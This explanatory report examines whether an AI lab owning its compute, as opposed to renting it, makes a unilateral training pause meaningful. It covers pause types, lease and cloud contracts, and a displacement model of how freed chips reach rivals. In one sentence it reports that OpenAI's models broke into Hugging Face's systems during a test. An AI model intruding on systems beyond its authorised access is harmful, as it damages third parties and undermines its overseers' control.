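# Whether an AI lab that owns its compute can make a unilateral pause meaningful

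## Pauses, computing capacity and who controls it

An AI lab pauses unilaterally when it stops some or all of its work on more capable models without an agreement that other labs will stop too. That work runs on compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and power that support them, and a pause frees some of it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, each halted or delayed part of their training in the second half of 2026. Both mostly use compute owned by other companies. Some of their rivals, most notably Google, own their compute, and there is an argument that a pause by an owner would be more meaningful.

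Suppose two labs each stop training on 100,000 chips on the same day. The first lab rents its chips from a cloud company. If it hands them back, the company can rent them to a competitor the following week, and the competitor then trains faster because the first lab stopped. The second lab owns its chips and the building that houses them, so it can switch them off or move them to safety research, and nobody else can use them unless it agrees. The first lab may also be able to leave its chips idle if it has a five-year contract and keeps paying for it. What ownership adds beyond a long lease depends on what the lab was doing with the chips, what exactly it stopped, and what powers it held over the machines.

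### What labs use compute for

Training a large model has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing and code. Thousands of chips work together on this one job, often for weeks or months. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, its large 2024 model, on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers also run experiments for both stages, mostly smaller training runs that test a change in method or data before they use it in a full run. Capabilities research consists of the training, experiments and production of training data that are meant to make a model more capable.

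Inference means running a trained model, whether for customers or for the lab's own staff. It overlaps with training, because every attempt a model makes during reinforcement learning is itself inference.

How a lab divides its chips among these uses limits how much compute a pause can free. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. Within the research share, experiments used more compute than final training runs, at least in 2024. Anthropic devotes a larger share to research. Less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Cancelling one big training run may therefore leave most of a lab's research chips as busy as before,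 while stopping all capabilities research would free roughly half of the lab's chips or more.

### What counts as a pause

News reports use the word "pause" for several different decisions. The narrowest is to stop a single training run or one type of training. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest deployment models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Yicai's *OpenAI：暂时放缓扩展速度* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also suspended frontier-model inference that could execute code in its research clusters, after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test.

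Stopping all capabilities research is a far bigger step, because the lab would also have to stop the experiments and data generation it uses to work out how to improve the next training run. OpenAI's August measures fell well short of this.

When a lab withholds a release, it has already trained the model and declines to sell it. Customers get nothing new, but the lab's researchers may still use the model, including to help build its successor, and its training machines can keep running. A lab can also delay training while it keeps selling its existing models. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic did this when it postponed pre-training of its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks.

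That delay belongs to a looser category, slowing down, which supporters call "pacing". In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and have outside evaluators confirm that they had done so, and said this did not mean halting training. Two months later, Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced the delay and also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei was objecting to a general stop, and Anthropic's delay still fits the broad definition of a unilateral pause, because the company held back some work on a more capable model and no rival had agreed to do the same.

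These distinctions matter for the argument about ownership because that argument depends on how much compute a pause frees. Withholding a release frees almost no research compute. A six-week delay frees a block of machines for six weeks, which is too short for most suppliers to find a new long-term customer for them. An open-ended stop to capabilities research frees hundreds of thousands of chips, and who owns them could then make a real difference.

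### From hourly rental to ownership

"Renting" is an informal word for a wide range of arrangements that give AI labs access to computing capacity. People in the industry talk of buying cloud capacity, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses "renting" to make clear that the customer owns none of the chips or buildings.

Hourly rental is the weakest form of control. The customer pays for the time it uses, stops when it likes, and has no say over who gets the machine next. Large labs mostly reserve a quantity of machines for several years instead, and generally pay less per hour for the commitment. Five-year terms are typical, according to SemiAnalysis analysts cited by Epoch AI. Even a long contract may not be secure. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX runs to May 2029, but Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* points out that either side can cancel it on ninety days' notice.

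A lab can also rent a whole site. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre near Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic also has a twenty-year lease on about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky. A sole tenant shares the machines with nobody, and its day-to-day position is close to an owner's.

Chips and buildings can also have different owners, and neither has to be the lab. A company set up for the purpose bought Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors put that company's debt at about $35 billion, most of it guaranteed by the chip firm Broadcom. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners will secure the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, and Anthropic will lease the compute from them for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*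 (Forlini, 2026) describes the programme as essentially standing up the company's own data centres, which overstates how much Anthropic will own.

At the far end, a firm owns both the chips and the building, but even this ownership is seldom absolute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors share ownership of some of the data centres built for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and will share ownership of Hyperion, a site Meta is building. A firm may also own a cluster outright but have pledged it as security for a loan, which gives the lender an interest in what happens to it.

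Control over machines is therefore a matter of degree, and it helps to ask who holds particular powers instead of who the owner is. Two of these powers are deciding what runs on the chips and keeping other people off them. An owner can exclude others by default, while a leaseholder can do so only if the contract allows it, and only until the contract ends. An owner can also sell or scrap the machines, which a leaseholder cannot do.

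A lab has even less control over some of the compute it uses than it would over machines rented by the hour. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own cloud services, running it on their own machines. Anthropic pays for that compute, but Epoch AI warns that a developer may lack operational control over such capacity and be unable to move it to research. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity made up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Anthropic could stop supplying the model, but it might have no say in how the machines were used next.

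### Who owns and who rents

Epoch AI estimates that five technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google is the largest holder. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google has around a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of that consists of TPUs, chips Google designed itself.

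Only some of the labs that build the most advanced models are part of these companies. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of the compute each lab had available for research and inference combined in December 2025, measured as the equivalent number of H100 chips.

| Lab | Compute available (90% range), millions of H100 equivalents | Whose machines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
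| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Mainly Amazon and Google; SpaceX and others from 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Mostly Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Mostly SpaceX, its parent |

Spending and capacity have grown a lot since then, but the division between owners and renters of compute has changed much less. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025. Anthropic was on course to increase its data centre capacity from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 in 2026, according to Parekh (2026) in *Anthropic’s Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO*.

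OpenAI and Anthropic train mainly on machines rented from suppliers. Epoch AI says that cloud partners own virtually all of the compute the two labs use. Anthropic buys some equipment, but on a small scale. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

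Google, Meta and SpaceX are integrated owners, firms that both develop frontier models and own the machines those models run on. But the parent company owns the machines, and its AI lab has to compete with other parts of the business for them. Google devoted around half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind got about half of the company's total, counting the cloud compute that runs DeepMind's own models, but the share could be as low as a third or as high as two thirds. Meta's AI lab competes with the software that picks posts and advertisements for the company's social networks. The lab's share is also about half, though Epoch AI admits the evidence is rough. If DeepMind's researchers stopped work, Google's management would decide how to use their chips, and it has advertising systems to run and cloud customers, including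 Anthropic, to supply.

An integrated owner can rent computing capacity to its rivals even when it has not paused anything, as SpaceX does. By mid-2026, SpaceX had chips equivalent to about 1.4 million H100s at its two Colossus sites. It rents Colossus 1, which accounts for about 280,000 of that total, to Anthropic, and in October it was due to begin renting a similar amount to Google for $920 million a month.

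Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, invest in it, buy its products and compete with it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini reported. So when a lab gives up rented machines, the supplier may hand them to its own AI lab instead of looking for another customer.

### When a pause is meaningful

A pause is meaningful if it slows the lab, does not speed up the lab's rivals by as much, and is credible to outsiders.

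A pause slows a lab by the difference between when it reaches a given level of capability and when it would have reached it without the pause. The length of the halt is a poor measure of this, because a lab that stops its main run for six weeks but spends them on experiments may recover much of the time afterwards. It therefore matters somewhat that Anthropic, according to Rojas, moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work, including pre-training and reinforcement learning, to projects such as alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. The delay can also appear later. When OpenAI paused in August, its chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones, according to Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*.

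A pause affects rivals largely through displacement, in which others use the capacity that the pausing lab gives up. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research compute at the end of 2025 was around 900,000 H100 equivalents, more than SpaceXAI's entire fleet at the time. If OpenAI had stopped all capabilities research and given up those machines, a buyer of SpaceXAI's size could have more than doubled its fleet. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's entire fleet was only 10–15% of the world's working AI compute, and that the five labs in the table together probably used less than half. Rivals with money could have bought chips elsewhere, so part of what they took from OpenAI would only have replaced those purchases.

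The net effect of a pause depends on who is ahead. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing by when anyone in a given jurisdiction develops AI above a set level of capability. If a pause sets a lab back two months and brings a rival forward two weeks, and the rival was already going to reach that level first, the pause brings that date two weeks closer. A pause by the leading lab can therefore do more good than the same pause by the lab in third place, regardless of who owns the compute.

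Believability is the hardest of the three to secure. Liu reported that when OpenAI made its August announcement, people outside the company could not check whether it had met its own safety conditions, and some suspected that labs might start citing safety to explain away training runs that had gone badly. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, which he calls the key step for verifying any promise about pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read Anthropic's October prospectus as saying that the company would adopt these evaluators on its own but leave any further steps to industry-wide agreement. The delay announced a month later went somewhat beyond that.

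Owning its compute does not obviously help a lab convince others that it has paused, and may make it harder. Anthropic's prospectus lists as a risk that its suppliers can gain insight into its business and its compute requirements. A supplier with that insight could be a witness to a pause, but a lab that runs its own data centres has no such witness unless it gives an outsider access.

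## The argument that a renter's pause helps its rivals

The main objection to a pause by a renting lab is that the compute it frees may end up with its competitors. The objection has five premises:

1. The pausing lab stops using some of its compute.
2. Control of that compute returns to the supplier.
3. The supplier finds other buyers for it.
4. Enough of those buyers are frontier rivals that use it for capabilities research.
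5. Compute is what limits those rivals, so more of it speeds them up.

Premise 2 is false for a lab that owns its machines, because the lab keeps control of them during a pause. It is also false for renters whose contracts let them keep machines they are not using. Any lab can make premise 1 false by giving the machines other work.

Nobody seems to have published this argument in full. The usual objection to a unilateral pause is the simpler one that competition keeps any lab from easing off alone. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta who signed a petition on slowing AI development acknowledged this, citing "intense competitive pressure". Axios compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, even though both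 would be better off if both held back.

The objection that rivals keep working during a pause applies equally to a lab that owns all its chips. The displacement argument is that rivals also speed up because the lab has stopped, and only this additional harm depends on who controls the chips.

Parts of the argument have appeared separately. In debates about national pauses, some people have objected that if one country stopped large training runs while factories kept making chips, the chips would go to countries with laxer rules. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* similarly argues that staff of a pausing lab may leave and speed up research at other companies.

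### How much of the freed capacity rivals would get

Suppose the world's suppliers provide S units of AI compute. The pausing lab gives up F of them and everyone else uses D. Suppliers cut their prices to fill the empty machines. Other buyers then rent more, and some suppliers offer less, for instance by delaying a new data centre.

Economists measure these responses with elasticities. The elasticity of demand, η, is the percentage by which other buyers increase their use when the price falls by 1%. The elasticity of supply, σ, is the percentage by which suppliers reduce what they offer after the same fall. If the price falls by a fraction x, other buyers take up ηDx more units and suppliers withdraw σSx. The price settles when these two amounts add up to what the lab gave up:

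ηDx + σSx = F

The price therefore falls by F/(σS + ηD), and other buyers take up F × ηD/(σS + ηD). If frontier rivals get a share φ of that, then:

rivals' gain = φ × F × ηD/(σS + ηD)

Suppose the pausing lab gives up 20 units in a market of 100, other buyers use the remaining 80, and rivals get 30% of whatever the other buyers take up. If supply is fixed (σ = 0), the other buyers take up all 20 units and rivals gain 6. If the supply and demand elasticities are both 1, the price falls by about 11%, suppliers withdraw 11.1 units, other buyers take up 8.9, and rivals gain about 2.7. If the supply elasticity is 3 instead, rivals gain only 1.3. These inputs are all assumptions. The formula is an approximation that works best for small changes, but an exact calculation with both elasticities at 1 gives nearly the same gain, 2.8 units.

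F includes only the capacity that returns to the market. If a lab keeps its machines idle, F and the rivals' gain are both zero, whether the lab owns the machines or rents them.

Climate economists use the same reasoning to study carbon leakage. When one country burns less coal, the world price of coal falls and other countries burn more. The fraction ηD/(σS + ηD) is the share of the cut that this increase offsets. Some economists have proposed that countries worried about leakage should buy coal deposits abroad and leave them in the ground, which is similar to a lab switching off chips it owns. Unlike unused chip time, though, coal left in the ground can still be used later.

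Carbon leakage also occurs when factories move abroad to escape a carbon price. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), a proposal to limit how much computation AI companies may use, coins the term "AI leakage" for AI companies relocating to avoid paying for allowances. Displacement after a pause occurs through the price of compute instead, without any company having to move.

The supply of compute responds more to price the longer a pause lasts. Once a supplier has bought its chips, running them costs little compared with what it paid, so it will keep renting them out even if the price falls a long way, and supply is almost fixed for the first few months. Over several years suppliers can build less, so a smaller share of the freed capacity reaches other renters. Displacement is therefore probably worst in a pause of medium length, which is long enough for a supplier to find a new tenant but too short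 for it to change its construction plans.

The formula also assumes that prices adjust until supply matches demand. In a severe shortage, some buyers cannot get machines at the going price and have to wait. Freed machines then go to those buyers without any price cut, so other buyers take up all of F, as they do when supply is fixed.

### Whether suppliers find other buyers

In the spring of 2026, a supplier with spare chips would have had little trouble renting them out. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reports that CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, had raised its prices by more than 20% and now required smaller customers to sign for three years instead of one. The head of another cloud company said that buyers had already claimed all the power available through 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that rents for the H100, a chip from 2022, rose by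 40%, and describes a rush to rent chips from both the largest cloud companies and smaller specialist ones.

GPU rents were much higher still by late November, according to later figures in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) and the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). The B200 and B300 are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and the H200 is from the generation before it.

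| Date (2026) | Chip | Rent per chip-hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About February | Blackwell | $2.75 | The Decoder |
| April | Blackwell | $4.08 | The Decoder |
| 24 November | H200 | $6.53 | 自由時報 |
| 28 November | B200 | $9.52 | EconoTimes |
| 28 November | B300 | $10.85 | EconoTimes |

The figures come from more than one price measure, so the comparison is rough. List prices are lower, but they also rose. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) puts the median advertised rent for the newest chips at $5.45 in November, up from $2.12 in October 2024, though that group includes a gaming card as well as data centre chips.

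Shares in AI companies fell in the autumn, partly because investors feared a glut of chips. On one day in late November, Nvidia lost nearly 6% and the cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius each lost 11% (Parekh, 2026, *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*). Chip rents also fell, but by much less than they had risen. Rent for the B300 was 24% below its October peak, and rents for the H200 and B200 were 16% and about 9% below their November highs. But renting a B200 still cost 48% more than in late August, and its rent rose again in the last week of November, so the fall in shares had not ended the shortage by then.

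The market may be looser in 2027. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply" in late November. Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate that shipments of AI chips will grow from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, and notes that new American rules against Chinese companies using chips in South-East Asia may send more chips to the United States. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, count 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction and expect about 50 gigawatts to open in 2027. They also think the shortage could move from buildings to chips. In that case other companies would still want a pausing lab's chips, because they would have empty data centres to fill.

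In November SemiAnalysis told its clients that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200 chips. SpaceX was already offering them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour each, 23% below the market rate. At that price the chips would earn roughly $180 million a month, so SpaceX has a strong reason to rent them out quickly. According to 自由時報, neither company had confirmed the report and Anthropic's reason was unclear, so nothing ties the reported decision to Anthropic's delay in training. But the report suggests that a supplier can act quickly, since SpaceX began looking for tenants before the chips were free. If it finds them in time, the chips may never be idle.

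Microsoft gave up much more capacity in early 2025, for commercial rather than safety reasons. *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025) reports that analysts at the brokerage TD Cowen found it had voided American leases for "a couple of hundred megawatts". It had also let agreements for more than a gigawatt expire. Later headlines reported two gigawatts of cancelled leases, but *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Barkin, 2025) points out that this figure covered only letters of intent, which did not bind Microsoft. The company kept about five gigawatts of leases under binding contracts. Still, it had signed so many letters of intent that they tied up much of the market and kept other companies out.

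TD Cowen reported in March 2025 that Google had taken over some of the capacity Microsoft dropped abroad, and Meta some of what it dropped in the United States. Both rivals develop frontier models, so the episode supports premises 3 and 4. It is an imperfect test because most of the capacity was still unbuilt, and because part of the demand had only changed supplier, whereas in a real pause the lab's demand would disappear. OpenAI was moving work from Microsoft to Oracle and others, and TD Cowen judged the overall effect "net neutral for third-party data center demand".

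Microsoft also froze about 1.5 gigawatts of data centres it was building for itself. According to Patel and colleagues, these projects already had power and permits. No rival could use the sites unless Microsoft sold them, which, according to the argument, is the advantage of being an owner. But Microsoft also delayed or cancelled orders for cooling and electrical equipment, which the manufacturers could then sell to someone else. An owner that cancels its chip orders during a pause would help its rivals in the same way, even if it keeps them from using the machines it already has.

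### Whether the buyers are frontier rivals

If other buyers took up the freed machines in proportion to the computing power they already use, rivals would get less than half, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the leading labs' combined share. The rest would go to users such as other AI developers, advertising systems and cloud customers.

A rivals' share of 30% may be about right for machines scattered across many data centres, but it looks too low for a whole site, because few companies need such a large block of connected chips and fewer can pay for one. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX had trouble linking that data centre to its other sites, where the chips did not match, and rented it to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX's other big tenant is Google. In July, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing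 deal* (2026) reported talks between Anthropic and Meta, which are also competitors.

Rivals would spend only part of the extra compute on research. Anthropic was so short of capacity when it made its deal with SpaceX that it had tightened subscribers' limits at busy times of day (Alderson, 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*). Chips rented to serve customers can still help research by letting the lab move other chips from inference to training. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a mathematical model of competing labs, assumes that labs in a race put half of their compute into capabilities research. At that rate, 3 of the 6 units that rivals gain in the fixed-supply example would go to research.

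The same model suggests that rivals may respond to a pause by doing less research. When one lab reduces its research to the share that would be best for all the labs jointly, its rivals reduce theirs part of the way toward that share. The labs in the model choose how to divide their compute but do not compete to rent it, so this result leaves out displacement. In practice, a pause could both give a rival more machines and reduce the pressure on it to hurry.

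### Whether compute is what limits rivals

OpenAI was short of compute in the spring of 2026. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company had to shelve projects for lack of it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI closed its video app Sora partly to free chips for coding and business products. Bank of America's analysts expected demand for compute to exceed supply until at least 2029. If Anthropic had given up machines that spring, OpenAI would have had plenty of uses for them.

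But doubling a lab's compute does not double the speed of its research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an AI race between two countries and includes a case in which research capacity grows with the square root of compute. In that case, a country with half its competitor's compute has 71% of its competitor's research capacity.

In the example above, suppose the rivals began with 24 of the 80 units that other buyers were using, and that they keep dividing their compute between research and customers in the same proportions. If supply is fixed, they gain 6 units, which increases their compute by 25% and, by the square-root rule, their research capacity by about 12%. Over a two-month pause they would gain about a week of progress, while the pausing lab could lose the full two months. If both elasticities were 1 instead, the rivals would gain about three days.

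The result is more worrying if one rival gets all the freed compute. A lab with 12 units that took over all 20 freed units would increase its research capacity by about 63% and gain more than five weeks of progress over two months. A renting lab should therefore worry more about one close competitor taking the whole block than about the average buyer. If the pausing lab led by only a month, such a competitor could pass it much sooner than it would have without the extra machines.

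How much a rival gains also depends on how far behind it is. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a trailing country that catches up at first through diffusion, picking up advances the leader has already made, and later relies more on its own research. With the model's values for the trailing country, that research produces as much as 1.7% of the leader's compute would, and a shortage of compute mainly slows the last part of the catch-up. If labs behave like the countries in this model, extra compute does little for a lab that still has a lot to copy and much more for one that has nearly caught up.

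### What does not move with the machines

Even if rivals rented every machine the pausing lab had used, the lab would keep its researchers, its training methods and any models it had not released. The rivals would gain only hardware, and would have to run their own methods on it. The pausing lab could later resume where it stopped, if it could get enough compute again.

Methods spread slowly between labs. By 2023, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), the leading developers had become reluctant to share even basic details of their models, such as architecture and the amount of compute used. Ways of getting more out of the same compute therefore spread mainly when employees changed companies. A pause by the leading lab also leaves its followers with fewer new advances to copy, which could offset some of what they gain from extra machines.

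The biggest threat to this advantage is that staff may leave, which owning the data centres does not prevent. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that a pause could anger people who work on capabilities, and that some of them might break it from inside or join a competitor. A lab that expects this has a strong incentive never to pause, so the essay recommends measures to keep those employees happy during a pause. A group of senior researchers who moved to a rival could help it more than the lab's old chips would, because they would bring the lab's methods with them.

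## What a renting lab keeps when it pauses

The second premise of the displacement argument is that control of unused compute returns to the supplier. Whether this happens depends on the renting lab's contracts. A long reservation may let the lab keep its rented machines idle. But the lab gives up capacity when it ends an hourly rental, lets a contract expire or turns down a planned expansion.

### Paying for capacity and holding it

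Large compute contracts are often take-or-pay, so the customer owes a minimum sum even if it doesn't use the capacity. But such a contract may not determine who controls the unused machines.

Amazon's standard cloud products separate a commitment to spend from a reservation of machines. Under a Savings Plan, a customer commits to spending a fixed amount per hour for one or three years in exchange for a discount, but Amazon sets no machines aside. A Capacity Reservation does set machines aside, and Amazon bills for them even when nothing is running. AI labs negotiate their own, much larger contracts, which can include a spending commitment, reserved machines, or both.

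Suppose a lab has promised a supplier $10 billion a year, and a pause cuts its use to $6 billion. The lab still owes the full $10 billion. If the contract reserves machines, 40% of them stand idle and F, the capacity that returns to the market, is zero. If the lab only promised to spend the money, the supplier can rent those machines to a rival and be paid for them twice, so F is 40% of the lab's machines.

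Other contract terms also affect who controls idle machines. Even a lab with a long reservation can lose machines it wants to keep if the supplier may reclaim idle ones or end the contract early. Limits on use could stop the lab from moving machines from training to other work. A right to sublet lets the lab recover some of its costs, but if it sublets to a competitor, the lab itself causes the displacement. Options on future capacity affect who gets machines that have not been built yet.

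### What Anthropic has signed

Anthropic published a prospectus in October 2026, before listing its shares on Nasdaq, so outsiders know more about its contracts than about most labs'. The table combines terms from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
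|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a similar breach, or for blocks of capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
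| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2026 into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once fixed terms end in January and March 2027; SpaceX can leave on the same terms |

A pause does not release Anthropic from these contracts, because it owes the three minimums "regardless of actual usage". If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, with some adjustments and exceptions.

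But the minimums are sums of money, and a duty to make up a shortfall in spending is equally consistent with a spending commitment and a reservation of capacity. The Microsoft contract looks more like a reservation, because Microsoft delivers the capacity in blocks and Anthropic can cancel any that do not arrive. The Amazon deal covers up to five gigawatts, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, but that maximum does not show how much capacity Amazon must hold for Anthropic at any one time.

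Whether premise 2 is true of Anthropic's cloud capacity depends on whether Anthropic may sublet its cloud machines, what limits there are on their use, and whether a supplier may reassign them when they are idle. Anthropic has not disclosed these terms. The 33 documents it filed with its prospectus include a chip lease and financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, but no cloud contract (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it did file, including the units that measure Amazon's capacity.

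The suppliers' own filings are also patchy. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared them with Anthropic's prospectus and found eighteen relationships, only four of which are named by both sides. The cloud company Akamai reported a commitment of about $11.6 billion from Anthropic, whose prospectus never names Akamai. Amazon reports its cloud backlog, the revenue customers have promised but Amazon has not yet earned, as a single total of roughly $578 billion. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum equals about 19% of that total, which indicates the size of the deal but not who controls idle machines.

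If a supplier did have the right to reclaim idle machines, Anthropic could avoid losing them by keeping them busy with customer work or safety research. It told investors that it manages its compute "as a single, fungible pool" (Rijo, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, 2026), so it could move this work onto whichever machines were at risk. This would work only while Anthropic had enough other work, so it suits a short delay better than a stop to all capabilities research.

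### Leased chips and leased sites

Anthropic's equipment leases probably give it firmer control than its cloud contracts do. A company that leases equipment normally has the right to keep particular machines until the lease ends, as long as it pays the rent. Anthropic has $161.2 billion of equipment leases with Broadcom, according to Rijo.

Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, which Anthropic can use only to pay the rent on leased chips. Broadcom accepts Anthropic's debt in place of the payment, so no cash changes hands. If the conditions of the loan still held during a pause, Anthropic could leave those chips idle for a time without paying cash for them. The debt would grow at 9% a year, or 13% on notes that Anthropic issued during what the agreement calls a breach period.

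Site and chip leases are separate and differ in length. Global Data Center Hub points out that some of Anthropic's power deals run for twenty years, while its chip leases run for five. A lab in that position could return its chips after five years and still keep competitors from using the building and its electricity for another fifteen. Keeping the site empty would hold rivals back if power and buildings were scarce, but much less if the shortage had moved to chips, as analysts at SemiAnalysis think it might.

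### OpenAI's contracts

In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially to list its shares (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*), so it has no public prospectus. By late October, Parekh expected the listing in 2027. The sums below therefore come from 2025 announcements and press reports, and later deals may have changed them.

Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier until January 2025. It then held a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it any new capacity contract before going elsewhere. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported a month earlier that OpenAI would buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years. OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion agreement with Amazon in November 2025, and its three contracts with CoreWeave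 that year were worth up to $22.4 billion.

CoreWeave told investors in its 2025 prospectus that its customers mostly sign multi-year take-or-pay contracts. If OpenAI's contracts are typical, it would keep paying CoreWeave during a pause. As with Anthropic's minimums, a duty to pay would not by itself mean that CoreWeave had to leave the machines empty.

Microsoft's former right of first refusal applied to new capacity and gave Microsoft no claim to machines OpenAI was already using. But such a right can matter when a lab resumes after letting its contracts lapse, because the lab would have to go first to a supplier that might by then be using its capacity for its own work.

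### Which machines a pausing lab would give up first

A lab that pauses for safety reasons may still want to save money. If so, it would move its remaining work onto the machines it has to pay for anyway, and end the rentals it can get out of soonest.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). About half of its $9.9 billion compute and infrastructure bill for the quarter therefore went on capacity it could soon let go. This capacity made up a smaller share of its machines, since short-term compute cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, according to Anthropic. The higher cost gives Anthropic another reason to drop this capacity first.

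Work other than serving customers, mostly research, took two thirds of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of the year. If that share held, stopping all of this work would have freed about $6.6 billion of capacity. Anthropic could then have let its $5.0 billion of short-term compute lapse, moved its customers onto the rest, and kept only about a quarter of the freed capacity idle, measured by cost. A lab that cared more about displacement than about its bill would renew the short-term contracts, even though it no longer needed the machines.

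The SpaceX deals cover more compute than any others Anthropic can end early. Payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is about $37 billion a year, more than the combined Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums, which come to $34 billion a year if spread evenly over their terms. Anthropic may spend more than those minimums, so SpaceX will not necessarily be its largest supplier. But much of Anthropic's compute will soon be under contracts that either side can end in three months.

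A paused lab could lose machines it wants to keep, because the owner can also give notice. If Anthropic paused and left SpaceX's chips idle, SpaceX could give notice and rent them to someone else at a higher price, or use them for its own AI lab. Neither company can give notice before the fixed terms end, so the earliest exits would come in about April and June 2027.

### A pause of weeks and a pause of years

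Anthropic is delaying pre-training only until January 2027. For almost all of that time, it could not have returned capacity under any of the four contracts in the table, except for blocks that Microsoft had failed to deliver. At most, a supplier with the right to use idle machines could have rented some of them out by the hour. During a pause this short, a lab that rents its compute is in nearly the same position as one that owns it.

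The difference begins to show after about six months, as short-term contracts lapse and notice periods run out. SpaceX is reportedly offering 50,000 chips to new tenants, an example of how capacity moves when a contract ends.

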